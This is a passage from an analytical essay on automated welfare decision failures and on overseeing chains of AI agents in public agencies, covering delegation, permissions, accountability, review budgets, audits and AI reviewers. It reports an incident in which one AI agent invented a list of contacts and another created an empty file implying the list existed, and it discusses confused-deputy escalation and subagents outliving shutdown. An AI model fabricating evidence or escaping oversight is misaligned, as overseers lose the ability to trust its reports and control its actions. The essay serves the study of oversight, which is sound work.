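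| MiDAS | Whether a claimant had committed fraud | About 44,000 wrong findings | 22 months for fully automated findings | Workers' lawyers, journalists |
| Arkansas home care | Weekly hours of care | Many of 8,800 | 28 months before the state court's order | Legal aid lawyers |
| Australian aged care | Funding level and priority | Unknown | Over a year, still in use | Families, assessors, a member of the design group |

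### What officials would have got wrong without the software

Families in the Netherlands would have lost just as much if officials had applied the same policies by hand, because the courts accepted all-or-nothing recovery and the anti-fraud team did not need an algorithm to find its targets. A fairer risk model would have changed which families were checked, but any family caught with a missing receipt would still have faced financial ruin. The use of nationality would have been wrong even under lenient recovery rules.

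Robodebt's program did its arithmetic correctly, and an official who followed the same policy would have calculated the same false debts. But officials could not have processed 20,000 cases a week, and some would have called an employer when the averaged income looked odd. Automation extended an unlawful method, which officials could apply to only a limited number of people, to hundreds of thousands.

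In Michigan, the legislature set the fourfold penalty, and officials deciding the cases themselves would also have imposed it. Accusing people of deliberate fraud because they had not answered a message was more clearly a fault of the system's design, since fraud depends on intent and no question about their intent had reached them. The software was also at fault for the coding errors in Arkansas. A nurse would not forget that cerebral palsy makes it hard to dress, and one nurse's mistake would not have affected everyone with the condition.

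In all four older cases, the responsible agencies received warnings before they changed course. Robodebt is the worst of the four, because officials had legal advice against the method before the scheme began. No technical improvement would have helped there, because lawyers and tribunal members had already told managers what a more accurate monitoring system would have shown. The promised savings gave managers a reason to ignore those warnings.

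### What carries over to language models and agents

These cases are poor evidence of how often automated programmes fail, because governments hold inquiries into disasters, not into programmes that work correctly. They are more useful for showing how long a serious failure can last and who has to find it.

The organisational causes of these failures do not depend on the type of software. An agency could give a language model the same savings target, send its questions to the same abandoned accounts and treat silence as an admission. An AI agent's power to act on its own decisions would not be entirely new either, since a computer's finding already led to seized wages under Michigan's system.

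Language models might make some of the old mistakes less likely. A model given a claimant's payslips could detect that she had started work in January, which Robodebt's formula could not do. It could also be used to ask her a follow-up question in ordinary language. But an agency determined to use averages could deny the model access to the payslips or permission to depart from the average, and it would need both.

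Other mistakes might last longer with a language model. Robodebt's letters were confusing, which led people to seek help. A language model could write each person a clear, courteous letter with plausible reasons for a debt that did not exist, and fewer people might question it. The fixed formulas also gave lawyers a specific rule to challenge. In Arkansas, an expert could compare the state's software with the published method and find the missing diagnoses. A lawyer checking a language model's decision in the same way would need the exact version, its instructions and every document it had received, which the agency might not have kept.

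## Organisations in which proxies direct other proxies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a version of Google run by AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, but an "AI Sundar" could run as many copies as the company had chips for. These copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set every product's strategy and review every change to the code. Patel claims that such a firm would have no *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interests when they have their own aims and information.

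Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work, and he is writing about future systems that can do almost anything a person can. But an agency head who let one proxy direct others would be relying on a modest version of the same idea, that software will carry her judgement down through the organisation more reliably than staff do.

### What copying removes and what it leaves

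People in a company disagree partly because they have different personal interests. A manager may hire more staff than necessary because running a bigger department brings higher pay. Copying one executive removes this source of disagreement only if the copied goal concerns the company rather than whoever holds the job. If the model has learned the goal of expanding "my division", 30,000 identical copies will have different aims, because each will try to expand its own division.

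Even if all the copies served the company, they would follow the executive's view of its interests, which its owners may not share. Patel himself expects an "intensified principal-agent problem" between AI managers, who would have all the information, and shareholders, who would have almost none. The conflict would then be between the firm's managers and its owners instead of within the firm. An agency head would be in the same position as the shareholders, because she would be outside the system that held the information.

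The copy must also match the original closely, and keep doing so as conditions change. Suppose an agency copies its head's judgement in January, and in June she reads a tribunal's ruling and decides that "on a good day" should count for more. The January copies will keep deciding as she did before until someone updates them. If they learn from their work, they will also diverge from one another. A copy that handles suspected fraud sees many exaggerated claims, while one that handles appeals sees many wrongful refusals, so after a year they may treat the same claim differently.

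Patel's answer is to merge what the copies learn. A central "mega-Sundar" would constantly send out specialised copies and reabsorb their knowledge through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the model. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Written summaries leave things out, as the one-page summary of the 400-page file did. Direct transfer between models could preserve more, but the agency head could not read it to learn why her proxies had started treating a phrase differently.

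Some disagreements would remain even if the copies communicated perfectly. If one copy has learned that the phrase "on a good day" often accompanies exaggeration, and another has learned that tribunals usually accept the phrase, the merged model has to give each lesson some weight. Choosing that weight is a policy decision that belongs to the agency head.

Patel accepts that a firm's internal planning needs an outside test, and he expects profits and losses to provide it. A benefits agency has no such test, because it loses no customers and saves money when it wrongly refuses claims. It depends instead on appeals, audits and elections, which work slowly and miss people who never complain.

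### From an instruction to a report

Few organisations have built long chains of AI agents so far. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted some online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. The main exception is programming, where a lead agent splits a job among several others. When customer-service systems use several agents, one typically hands the whole query to a specialist, so little information gets lost.

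Suppose the agency head tells a coordinating proxy to clear a backlog of 5,000 disability claims by the end of the month. She would accept a delay if some claims needed more evidence, but she does not say so. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses research on human organisations to explain what can go wrong here.

In aviation, an *authority gradient* is a gap in rank or experience wide enough to hinder communication, because juniors do not speak up and seniors leave out things juniors need to hear. A powerful coordinating model could likewise send a weaker model a task it cannot do, and the weaker model might attempt it anyway because its training favours following instructions. Subordinates also have a *zone of indifference*, the range of orders they carry out without scrutiny. For current models, this zone covers almost anything that does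 not trigger a safety rule. A misunderstanding of "clear the backlog" could therefore pass down the whole chain without an objection.

The coordinator then divides the work. One agent extracts facts from each file, another compares them with the criteria and a third writes the letter. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a system should keep dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each piece. This suits programming, where a test can show whether code works, better than it suits a disability claim. Anyone can verify that a doctor's letter contains the figure "200 metres", but no test can settle how much weight to give the phrase "on a good day". If the coordinator creates only pieces that are easy to verify, every piece can pass its check even though none includes the question that should decide the claim.

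A bad division of work is also hard to repair later, which makes compounding errors harder to stop. Reid and colleagues cite a study of chains in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Each agent then needs permissions, which both frameworks recommend narrowing at every handover. The extracting agent, for example, might get read-only access to one claimant's file until it finishes. It can still gain power through what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose the extracting agent finds a page missing and asks a payments agent to suspend the claimant's existing benefit until the page arrives. If the payments agent treats any request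 from another agent in the system as authorised, the extracting agent can in effect stop payments, although nobody changed its permissions.

Reid and colleagues recommend checking the principal's authority again at every sensitive action. This means comparing the request with what the principal has authorised, but an instruction such as "clear the backlog" leaves it unclear whether an agent may suspend a payment. The agency head would have to list such powers in advance, or the payments agent would have to ask her.

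Some agents can also create others. The legal scholar Noam Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that, under common law, human agents can normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach her. He thinks this rule could perhaps be adapted to AI. An agency that followed it would state which proxies may create others and for what work. The agency would also need a way to stop them all, because if its head discovers a mistake and shuts down the coordinator, the agents it created may go on sending refusals. Reid and colleagues suggest a shutdown signal that reaches every subordinate, automatic expiry times and a cap on how many agents can run.

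Finally, the agents report back up the chain. Nobody can watch every agent if the chain is long, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the one directly below it and send a cryptographically signed summary upwards. In their example, a summary gives a quality score of 0.87 for a completed subtask. The signature shows which agent produced the summary and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the score is right. The agency head may eventually see only that the system closed 5,000 claims with an average score of 0.93.

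The number of agents a manager depends on can grow very quickly. If she supervises five coordinators, each directing 20 agents that each direct 20 more, she has 2,000 agents at the bottom of the chain but reads only five reports. *Span of control* is the number of subordinates one person can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues say organisations must establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. They give no general number because the answer depends on the work.

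### Messages that lose or invent facts

Reid and colleagues illustrate a bad handover with a travel request. A contractor asks his company's chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent fills in the missing details with what is usually true of the company's travellers, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the blank fields would have prompted the booking agent to ask.

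But a form, like a decision tree, can leave out a decisive fact. If the form had a field for how far the claimant can walk but none for how often they can walk that far, the next agent would have less reason to ask a question than if it had received the doctor's sentence.

A chain can also spread a claim that one of its agents made up. In mid-2025, four agents in AI Digest's public experiment, the AI Village, were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model, asked to look it up, created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days and each spent more than eight hours on it, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. The four agents came from more than one company, so using models from different companies was not enough to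 prevent the mistake. Newer models may make it less often.

### Where the trail of responsibility breaks

Suppose a chain like this refused the man's disability claim. The extracting agent entered "200" in the field as designed, the comparing agent applied the criterion correctly, and the letter accurately stated the reason. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why nobody may be able to say what caused the refusal. The records may be incomplete, or complete but too tangled for anyone to identify the decisive step. Better records help with both of these problems. They don't help with the third, which is that there may be no decisive step because each agent did something reasonable with what it received.

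An investigator may also identify the agent at fault but not the person responsible for it. This happens when several teams share one login, or when an agent serves several teams without recording which one it was working for. Agencies can fix both problems with existing technology by giving each agent its own identity and a named owner.

Tracing becomes harder when a chain crosses into another organisation. Reid and colleagues sort such systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all of them, several may agree on rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. If the benefits agency's proxy asks a hospital's agent for a "complete" record, the agency may mean every page while the hospital takes it to mean only the latest summary. Neither can inspect the other's agent or logs unless they have agreed to allow it. The agency also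 cannot take back medical records it has sent, or cancel a binding commitment, without the other side's cooperation or a legal process.

Reid and colleagues' warning about customers suggests that an organisation can enter these more exposed settings without choosing to, although they describe entry as a choice. If the claimant lets an AI assistant fill in the agency's online form, the assistant becomes part of the chain, and the agency cannot examine it. The assistant might itself drop "on a good day", and the agency's records would then show that the claimant had written "200 metres".

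### Officials who question or refuse orders

An order that passes through a human hierarchy reaches many people who might object to it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes two purposes of a bureaucracy that can conflict when someone does object. Officials should faithfully carry out the laws that elected representatives pass, and they should provide *stewardship*, which means preserving the state's long-term ability to serve the public. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal official carries out an order as if he agreed with it. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues that stewardship depends on officials having different moral outlooks, so that some question an instruction or blow the whistle when others would not.

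Suppose a minister secretly orders an agency to refuse valid claims. If each of 400 caseworkers independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the order, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent. If five engineers, each equally likely to report it, can carry out the order by changing a proxy's instructions, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The true gap may be smaller, because caseworkers share managers and fears and so do not decide independently. Managers may also ignore a report, as they ignored the legal advice against Robodebt.

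The same arithmetic applies to orders that ought to be carried out. Suppose voters elect a government that promised the benefit to people whose illness comes and goes. Caseworkers who think this too generous could demand extra evidence or quietly keep refusing claims, and voters could not remove them. Schmitz and Bryson cite the view that public bodies are legitimate only to the extent that the public can trust them to pursue the goals elected representatives set. A claimant also has reason to want the claim decided by a proxy that applies the new law rather than by a caseworker who dislikes it.

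Human staff do not always resist abuse either. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a disciplined bureaucracy can help a new government pursue harmful aims quickly, and that AI could make the discipline stricter by monitoring officials. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often officials' refusals prevent abuse or block lawful policy.

An agency can keep some of the benefit of refusal, with fewer drawbacks, by protecting officials who object openly while still expecting them to apply the law. Unlike quietly ignoring a rule, objecting in writing leaves the decision with the elected principal. Officials can object only if they see the instructions that the proxies receive and some of the results.

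Tomašev and colleagues propose agents that would challenge a request, or ask a person to verify it, if the request was permitted but ambiguous in context. This could catch honest misunderstandings, but it offers less protection against a minister acting in bad faith, because identical agents would tend to object together or not at all, and whoever controls their instructions could try to switch the objections off. If the developer made the refusals impossible to switch off, a private company would hold a veto over an elected government. Schmitz and Bryson suggest that testers try to turn a system against the public before a hostile government can.

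### Who answers for the chain's decision

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts between agents. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake harms A, A claims against B, and B against C. In long chains they would add *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

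An agent can accept liability only if a person or firm can pay on its behalf. The benefits agency may own every agent in the chain, in which case it would be claiming against itself. Even if an outside vendor paid compensation, the man would still need a correct decision on his claim. It suits an agency better to have its agents stop and ask, as long as the requests are few enough for someone to consider them.

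Schmitz and Bryson would object to treating the agents as accountable. They call an arrangement an *ethics sink* when responsibility disappears because people mistakenly assign it to something that cannot bear it. Accountability depends on people's lasting aversion to penalties such as losing a job or their freedom. Engineers can alter or delete anything in a program that resembles this aversion, so Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only humans can answer for the program's decisions.

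They also hold that ethics sinks are avoidable, because people decide whether a system keeps records and whether anyone can check its output. Under their framework, agencies should keep clear and just lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify what a system produces, and use AI only where it undermines neither the faithful execution of laws nor stewardship.

On this view, an agency should name a responsible person for each part of a chain before it runs, and should treat any decision that nobody answers for as the agency's own negligence. Someone is then responsible even when no single step caused the harm. But the named person needs enough power to change what the chain does. Otherwise she is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a system she could not control.

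Verification is the hardest demand to meet. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check a system's results without understanding how it works. In their example, an AI system highlights the disputed points in two documents, and a person confirms that it identified them correctly. But this check, like the agency head's check of the one-page summary, would not reveal any points the system had missed.

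Kolt also starts from the fact that software does not respond to rewards and punishments as people do, but he is more worried about control. Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A bonus does not motivate a program, and a program built to value its own money would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they are incompetent at a task, which a bonus would not fix. Monitoring is difficult when agents act faster than people can follow and make decisions that people cannot interpret. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. Enforcement through fines or dismissal has little effect on software, and an agency may depend on a system too heavily to shut it down.

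In a human ministry, a minister who fears parliament can discipline a director, who can discipline a manager. In a chain of proxies, this pressure stops at the last human. The threat of dismissal may make the agency head more careful, but she cannot pass it on to the software coordinator. If Kolt is right, she needs controls that work regardless of the software's objective, such as narrow permissions and a tested shutdown procedure.

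Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that an agent should take account of people other than its user, such as claimants when the user is a benefits agency. Liability could extend to the companies that build and sell the agents, since companies respond to financial penalties.

An agency could follow Schmitz and Bryson's advice, name an official for every step and still be unable to prevent thousands of wrong refusals. Kolt's argument also has a limit. Principals rely on incentives because they cannot directly change how an employee thinks, but an agency can rewrite the instructions of proxies it controls. It cannot rewrite those of a hospital's agent or a claimant's assistant, so it has to rely on agreements with the people behind them or check what the agents send.

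## Choosing which decisions a human reviews

Reading all 100,000 disability claims for 20 minutes each would take about 33,000 hours a year, the full-time work of the twenty caseworkers whom the proxy replaced. If the agency keeps two of them as reviewers, they can read 10,000 files, and somebody has to choose which ones. The number of errors that remain is

errors left = n p (1 − r d)

where n is the number of decisions, p is the proxy's error rate, r is the review rate and d is the detection rate. The proxy gets 2,000 claims wrong. If the reviewers pick files at random, they read a tenth of those errors, recognise half of what they read and leave 1,900. If the 10,000 files they pick contain 60 per cent of the errors, 60 per cent takes the place of r and only 1,400 remain.

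Choosing the batch well matters even more once we count reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers overturn 1 per cent of the correct decisions they read, reviewing a random batch leaves almost as many errors as before, but reviewing the better batch corrects 600 errors and adds only 88.

Asking reviewers to work faster can leave more errors uncorrected. If they halved their time per file to read 20,000 files, and their detection rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent, 1,920 errors would remain, slightly more than at the slower pace. The agency therefore has to budget enough time for reviewers to read each file carefully.

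### Random audits

Reviewing randomly chosen decisions corrects few errors, but the agency needs it to estimate how many there are. If auditors read 300 randomly chosen files and find no errors, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

That calculation assumes auditors recognise every error they read. If they recognise only half, the same clean result puts the limit near 2 per cent, which is no lower than the proxy's actual rate. Auditors therefore need more time per file than ordinary reviewers, and should decide each case before seeing the proxy's answer.

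A clean audit is also weak evidence that the proxy treats small groups correctly. If the proxy wrongly refuses all 100 claimants with a rare illness, a sample of 300 has about a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. The auditors would have to read nearly 3,000 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, and they might then dismiss that single refusal as a slip.

*Stratified sampling* reduces this problem by dividing the cases into groups and sampling each separately. Suppose the proxy's 2,000 errors are exactly the claims that depend on a phrase like "on a good day". Careful auditors who read 150 of those claims and 150 others will find an error in every file from the first group and none in the second. The proxy is wrong in half of the files they read but in only 2 per cent of all claims, so they must weight each group by its size to estimate the overall error rate. Once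 they have found the pattern, the agency should change the proxy's instructions instead of reading more files.

However, the agency can draw that sample only if someone already suspects that such phrases matter. A search for "good day" would also miss a letter that says the claimant can walk 200 metres "but pays for it afterwards". The agency cannot simply create a group for every possibility, because taking 300 files from each of 100 groups would give its auditors 30,000 files to read.

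### How Social Security checks its own examiners

Agencies had to choose which decisions to check long before they had AI proxies. In the United States, state examiners decide most disability claims for the Social Security Administration (SSA), and Congress requires the SSA to review at least half of the awards to adults before paying them. In the 2024 fiscal year it reviewed 354,496 of 691,173 awards, according to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. Reviewers sent 4.1 per cent back for correction, and the SSA projected that 1.6 per cent would become refusals.

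The Social Security Administration selects these files with a statistical model that picks awards with a high probability of serious error, according to its *Annual Data for Pre-effectuation Review (PER) of Disability Determinations*, which covers 2012 to 2016. The 1.6 per cent therefore probably overstates the error rate among the awards nobody reviewed, though only a random sample of those awards could confirm it.

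The reviews cost about $60 million, or roughly $170 each, and about one in 62 changed the outcome. The SSA still estimates that they will save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, because a single disability award is worth so much. When each error is expensive, a low rate of corrections is a poor reason to stop reviewing.

But the SSA also expects appeals to restore about 45 per cent of the awards that its reviewers take away. This is a reason not to treat every change the reviewers make as a correction, although it isn't their error rate, because some claimants will win with new evidence. The programme also looks only for wrong awards, which cost the government money. A claimant whom an examiner wrongly refused has to find the error and appeal.

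The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended a broader kind of checking in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021). The recommendation defines quality assurance as internal review that finds and fixes problems in single cases and across a whole programme, such as a legal standard that examiners misapply or a failure to accommodate disabled people. Such problems may never lead to an appeal, because the people affected may not know about them. For an AI proxy, reviewing the whole programme matters more than reviewing single cases, because one correction to the proxy's instructions can fix thousands of decisions.

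### Asking the proxy where it is unsure

*Escalation* means passing a case from the proxy to a person before a decision takes effect. The simplest way to choose these cases is to have the proxy report its confidence in each decision and escalate any case below a threshold. This works well for an illegible scan or two contradictory letters, if the proxy detects the problem.

Reviewing only low-confidence decisions doesn't catch errors the proxy makes confidently. A proxy that extracts "200 metres" and applies a 200-metre rule has no reason to report low confidence. Suppose the low-confidence tenth of claims contains 1,200 of the 2,000 errors, and reviewers correct 600 of them. The proxy then confidently misreads a new rule in 3,000 other claims. The reviewers still receive the same uncertain files and correct 600 errors, so they can't tell from their work that the number of errors left has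 risen from 1,400 to 4,400.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, argues that an organisation should keep an AI system's reported confidence separate from its record of accuracy. Relying on confidence thresholds will give an overconfident system too much authority and an underconfident one too little. The agency can use its random audit to check whether the proxy is right in 99 per cent of the cases where it reports 99 per cent confidence. It would have to repeat the check whenever the vendor updated the model.

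The agency could also escalate claims based on warning signs other than the proxy's own confidence score, such as a recently changed rule, missing documents, or different answers when the proxy runs twice on the same claim. Running the proxy twice would catch some of the erratic errors that language models make, but not a misreading that it repeats every time.

### Reviewing what would do the most harm

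An unlikely error may do far more harm than a likely one. To compare decisions for review, the agency can multiply the chance of an error in each by the harm it would do and by the chance that a reviewer would catch it, then divide by the minutes the review takes.

If a $50 late-filing penalty has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a reviewer who needs two minutes and catches half of such errors saves an expected $1.25 a minute. If a refused benefit worth $5,200 a year has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and takes 20 minutes to review, a reviewer who catches the same share of errors saves an expected $1.30 a minute. The two are almost equal on this measure, but the agency could reasonably put the refusal first, because a person who loses $5,200 may lose her home, while about a hundred people could each absorb a $50 loss.

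Human reviewers have to check decisions such as evictions and deportations before they take effect, because an agency can't fully repair the harm afterwards. They can check reversible decisions later, which avoids delaying those cases. For example, an agency that wrongly withholds a benefit can still pay it late, with interest.

A threshold based on stakes can miss small harms to many people. The proxy that underpaid everyone by $10 a week cost claimants $1 million a week together, yet no single case would have looked important enough to escalate. Officials also tend to know the typical stakes of a type of decision better than the stakes for a particular person.

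Canadian federal departments assess the stakes of each system with a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the resulting impact level determines which safeguards they must adopt. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Q-1772* (2023) lists seven immigration tools, for applications ranging from visitor visas to sponsored refugees, all at level 2. A department can use the rating to decide how cautious to be with visitor visas in general, but not to identify individual applications with high stakes, such as one from a person trying to reach a dying parent.

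### Automating only the favourable decisions

Canada's immigration department also uses software that can approve parts of routine applications but cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), which briefs the minister for questions in Parliament. An officer assesses every application that the software does not approve. The department began in 2018 with visitor visa applications from China and India, where volumes were high.

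The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that most of the tools approve only an applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. The software gives final approval by itself only to some applicants for an electronic travel authorisation and some applicants under an emergency measure for Ukrainians.

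This arrangement protects applicants from refusals that no officer has read, the error that hurts them most. The officer also starts without a recommendation to refuse that could anchor her judgement. But she may still infer something from the software passing the case to her. If officers would approve 80,000 of 100,000 applications and the software approves 50,000 of those, the remaining pile contains 30,000 good applications and 20,000 bad ones. The refusal rate she sees doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, which could make her more suspicious of every file.

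The department seems aware of this risk. It teaches officers that a lack of automatic approval is not a reason to refuse. It also has a tool that searches for patterns in confirmed fraud cases and uses them to select applications for extra verification. The department does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide those applications. The briefing note gives no figures on whether these precautions work. A department could test them by sending officers a random selection of applications that the software would have approved, without identifying them, and checking how many the officers refuse.

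The number of staff needed to review every refusal depends on how many claims an agency refuses. If the disability agency refuses 40,000 claims a year, reading them all would take eight full-time caseworkers. Nobody would read the awards, though, and wrong awards could increase until they threatened the programme's budget or public support. Social Security does the opposite because it considers wrong awards the worse mistake. It checks awards before payment and leaves refusals to appeal.

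A rule that lets software issue only approvals also does not help when a decision has no clearly favourable outcome. Australia's aged-care algorithm always awards a funding level, but A$10,731 is too little for someone who needs A$78,106. In a child support case, a decision that favours one parent disadvantages the other.

### When corrected results hide a weak proxy

Any of these methods can hide a decline in the proxy's accuracy if the agency checks only the decisions it issues after review. Suppose the proxy makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions and reviewers correct 1,000 of them, so the agency reports 99 per cent accuracy. The next year the proxy makes 3,000 errors in the same number of decisions, reviewers correct 2,000, and the agency again reports 99 per cent. An agency head who sees only that figure might conclude that the proxy needs fewer reviewers, although its own error rate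 has risen from 2 to 3 per cent.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. He separates a system's raw success rate, before anybody corrects it, from the corrected rate that the organisation delivers, and argues that only the raw rate should determine how much authority the system gets. His equation for the corrected rate is

corrected = raw + (1 − raw) × c × K/N

where c is the share of errors a reviewer catches and K/N is the share of outputs reviewed. This is the review-budget formula in terms of successes instead of errors. He also divides the corrected rate by the raw rate to get a masking index. In his example, a system that is right 66.7 per cent of the time appears to be right 90 per cent of the time after correction, which gives an index of 1.35.

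That index would be less useful to the disability agency. In the second year of the example, it would be 99 divided by 97, or about 1.02, even though reviewers were removing two-thirds of the proxy's errors. An agency with an accurate proxy would learn more by comparing error counts before and after review.

Azevedo's equation also shows when review cannot deliver what a principal wants. The required review rate is

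(target − raw) ÷ [(1 − raw) × c].

If a system is right 55 per cent of the time, the target is 80 per cent and reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors, people would have to review at least 85 per cent of outputs. If the disability agency wanted 99 per cent accuracy from a proxy that is right 98 per cent of the time, reviewers who catch half of all errors would have to check every claim. Any higher target would require reviewing more than 100 per cent of claims, so the agency would have to improve the proxy or its reviewers. These figures assume random selection, so a good method of choosing files could lower them.

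His rule for distributing delegated work is less convincing. It gives the proxy the most work on tasks it gets right about 75 per cent of the time, and less on tasks where its accuracy is higher or lower. He reasons that review achieves little where errors are rare or where most outputs need redoing. That is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' hours, but his formula allocates the work the proxy handles under oversight. Taken literally, it would give the proxy more of the work it does moderately well than of the work it does almost perfectly.

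Azevedo has tested the theory only on simulations that follow his own equations and on a partly real, reconstructed software project with 2,400 items. In the simulations, a policy based only on corrected results gave the system 36 per cent too much authority. He assumes that each output is simply right or wrong, that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors and that different parts of the system fail independently. The last two assumptions fail when reviewers tire or when parts of the system make the same mistakes, but the practical advice does not depend on those two. An agency can keep a random sample of the proxy's decisions as they stood before review, establish the right answers independently and track the sample's error rate over time.

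### Changing the amount of review over time

A fixed review rate wastes effort when errors are rare and is too low when they cluster. With the modest correlation used earlier in the 100,000-claim example, confirming a single error raises the chance that another decision is wrong from 2 to about 7 per cent, so it would make sense for reviewers to read more files after finding an error.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, build a model around this idea for an AI agent working on one long task. They use a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily makes further incidents more likely. In a simplified form, the incident rate at time t is

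λ(t) = μ + Σ a e^(−b(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the normal rate, a is the jump after an earlier incident at time tᵢ, and b is how fast the effect fades. If an agent normally makes one error every ten hours and each error adds 0.2 an hour, the rate just after a first error is three times the normal one.

In the model, a supervisor chooses how hard to check and how urgently to switch between running the project herself with AI help and letting the AI run it alone. Her time and each handover cost money. The model assumes that she sees incidents promptly and that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another.

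The evidence that errors cluster comes from real logs of AI agents. In one dataset of coding sessions, knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in 78 test sessions with 52 incidents. A second dataset, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions, gave a similar result. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, partly because the first dataset's labels are provisional.

The control policy itself was tested only in simulation. Its score combined the project's benefits, costs and risks. When the AI started in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for permanent AI control. When the human started in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. The right amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in charge, the human was in control 0.9 per cent of the time if each incident raised the risk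 by half as much as in the standard setting, and 73.6 per cent if by one and a half times as much.

A benefits agency seldom learns of its errors promptly, because a wrong refusal may come to light only when a tribunal rules on it months later, and by then the cluster of errors may be over. A policy that reduces human review after a period with few reported errors could therefore reduce it while errors are clustering, unless the agency keeps auditing a random sample of decisions at a steady rate.

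Dixon's proposal adjusts authority gradually instead of switching it on and off. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independent, validated reference process:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The weight α on the proxy's proposal runs from 0 to 1. If the reference process would award $100 a week, the proxy proposes $60 and α is 0.25, the claimant gets $90. A Bayesian model estimates current conditions and updates those estimates as evidence arrives. The policy then uses them to set α, and is designed to give the AI less weight when the estimates are uncertain, have just shifted sharply or point to large losses.

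Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulated financial markets. The policy got the best governance score when the AI was unstable, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the reference process did slightly better. But Dixon's policy is built to optimise what the governance score measures. On risk-adjusted investment returns, a plain confidence threshold had the same average rank as his policy.

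Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, but did not run the policy live. As he improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. Over the same range, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. He says the replay tests how the policy behaves, not whether it makes money, but it shows that an AI can gain authority as the measured quality of its evidence improves, even while outcomes get worse.

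His formula suits amounts of money better than disability decisions, which are either yes or no. An agency could instead treat α as the share of claims the proxy decides alone. It would also need an independent recommendation for comparison. A trading firm can get one cheaply from an existing model, but a benefits agency may have to pay a caseworker to read the file.

### A second AI system as reviewer

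An AI reviewer seems to remove the budget problem because it can read all 100,000 files. The share of files reviewed, r, becomes 1, and the result depends only on the detection rate, d. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, an automated check caught far more than the human testers did, so a machine's detection rate can be high when someone has clearly defined the danger in advance.

It is likely to be lower when the reviewer resembles the proxy, since models share many errors. In the earlier example of two models, each got 2,000 claims wrong, and 1,020 of those errors were shared. The models therefore disagree on 1,960 claims, and the proxy is wrong in half of them. If a caseworker reads only the disputed files and decides 80 per cent of them correctly, she corrects 784 of the proxy's errors and introduces 196. That leaves about 1,410 errors, nearly the same as reviewing the well-chosen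 batch of 10,000, but she reads only about a fifth as many files. She should also find it easier to stay alert, because the proxy is wrong in half the files she reads.

Errors that the models share will never show up as disagreements for her to review, and a third similar model would expose few of them. The agency should therefore use part of its random audit to check claims on which the models agree, since roughly 1 in 100 of those is wrong.

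When models judge answers, they are also influenced by features that have little to do with correctness. Azevedo cites research showing that they favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. Yan and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside help failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. Outside feedback, including from people, helped models repair code more than their own feedback did. Newer models may do better, but the findings suggest giving the reviewer something the proxy did not have.

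In the disability agency, the reviewer could read the doctor's original letter. If the proxy and its reviewer both work from a form on which an earlier program has entered "200", the reviewer can only check 200 metres against the rule. Azevedo's simulations include cases like this, where several checks depend on one source, and he recommends correcting the source instead of adding checks at the end. The agency could also give the reviewer a different task from the proxy's. A second model is more likely to find the words "on a good day" if it is asked to search the whole file for anything that favours the claimant than if it is asked whether the refusal looks right.

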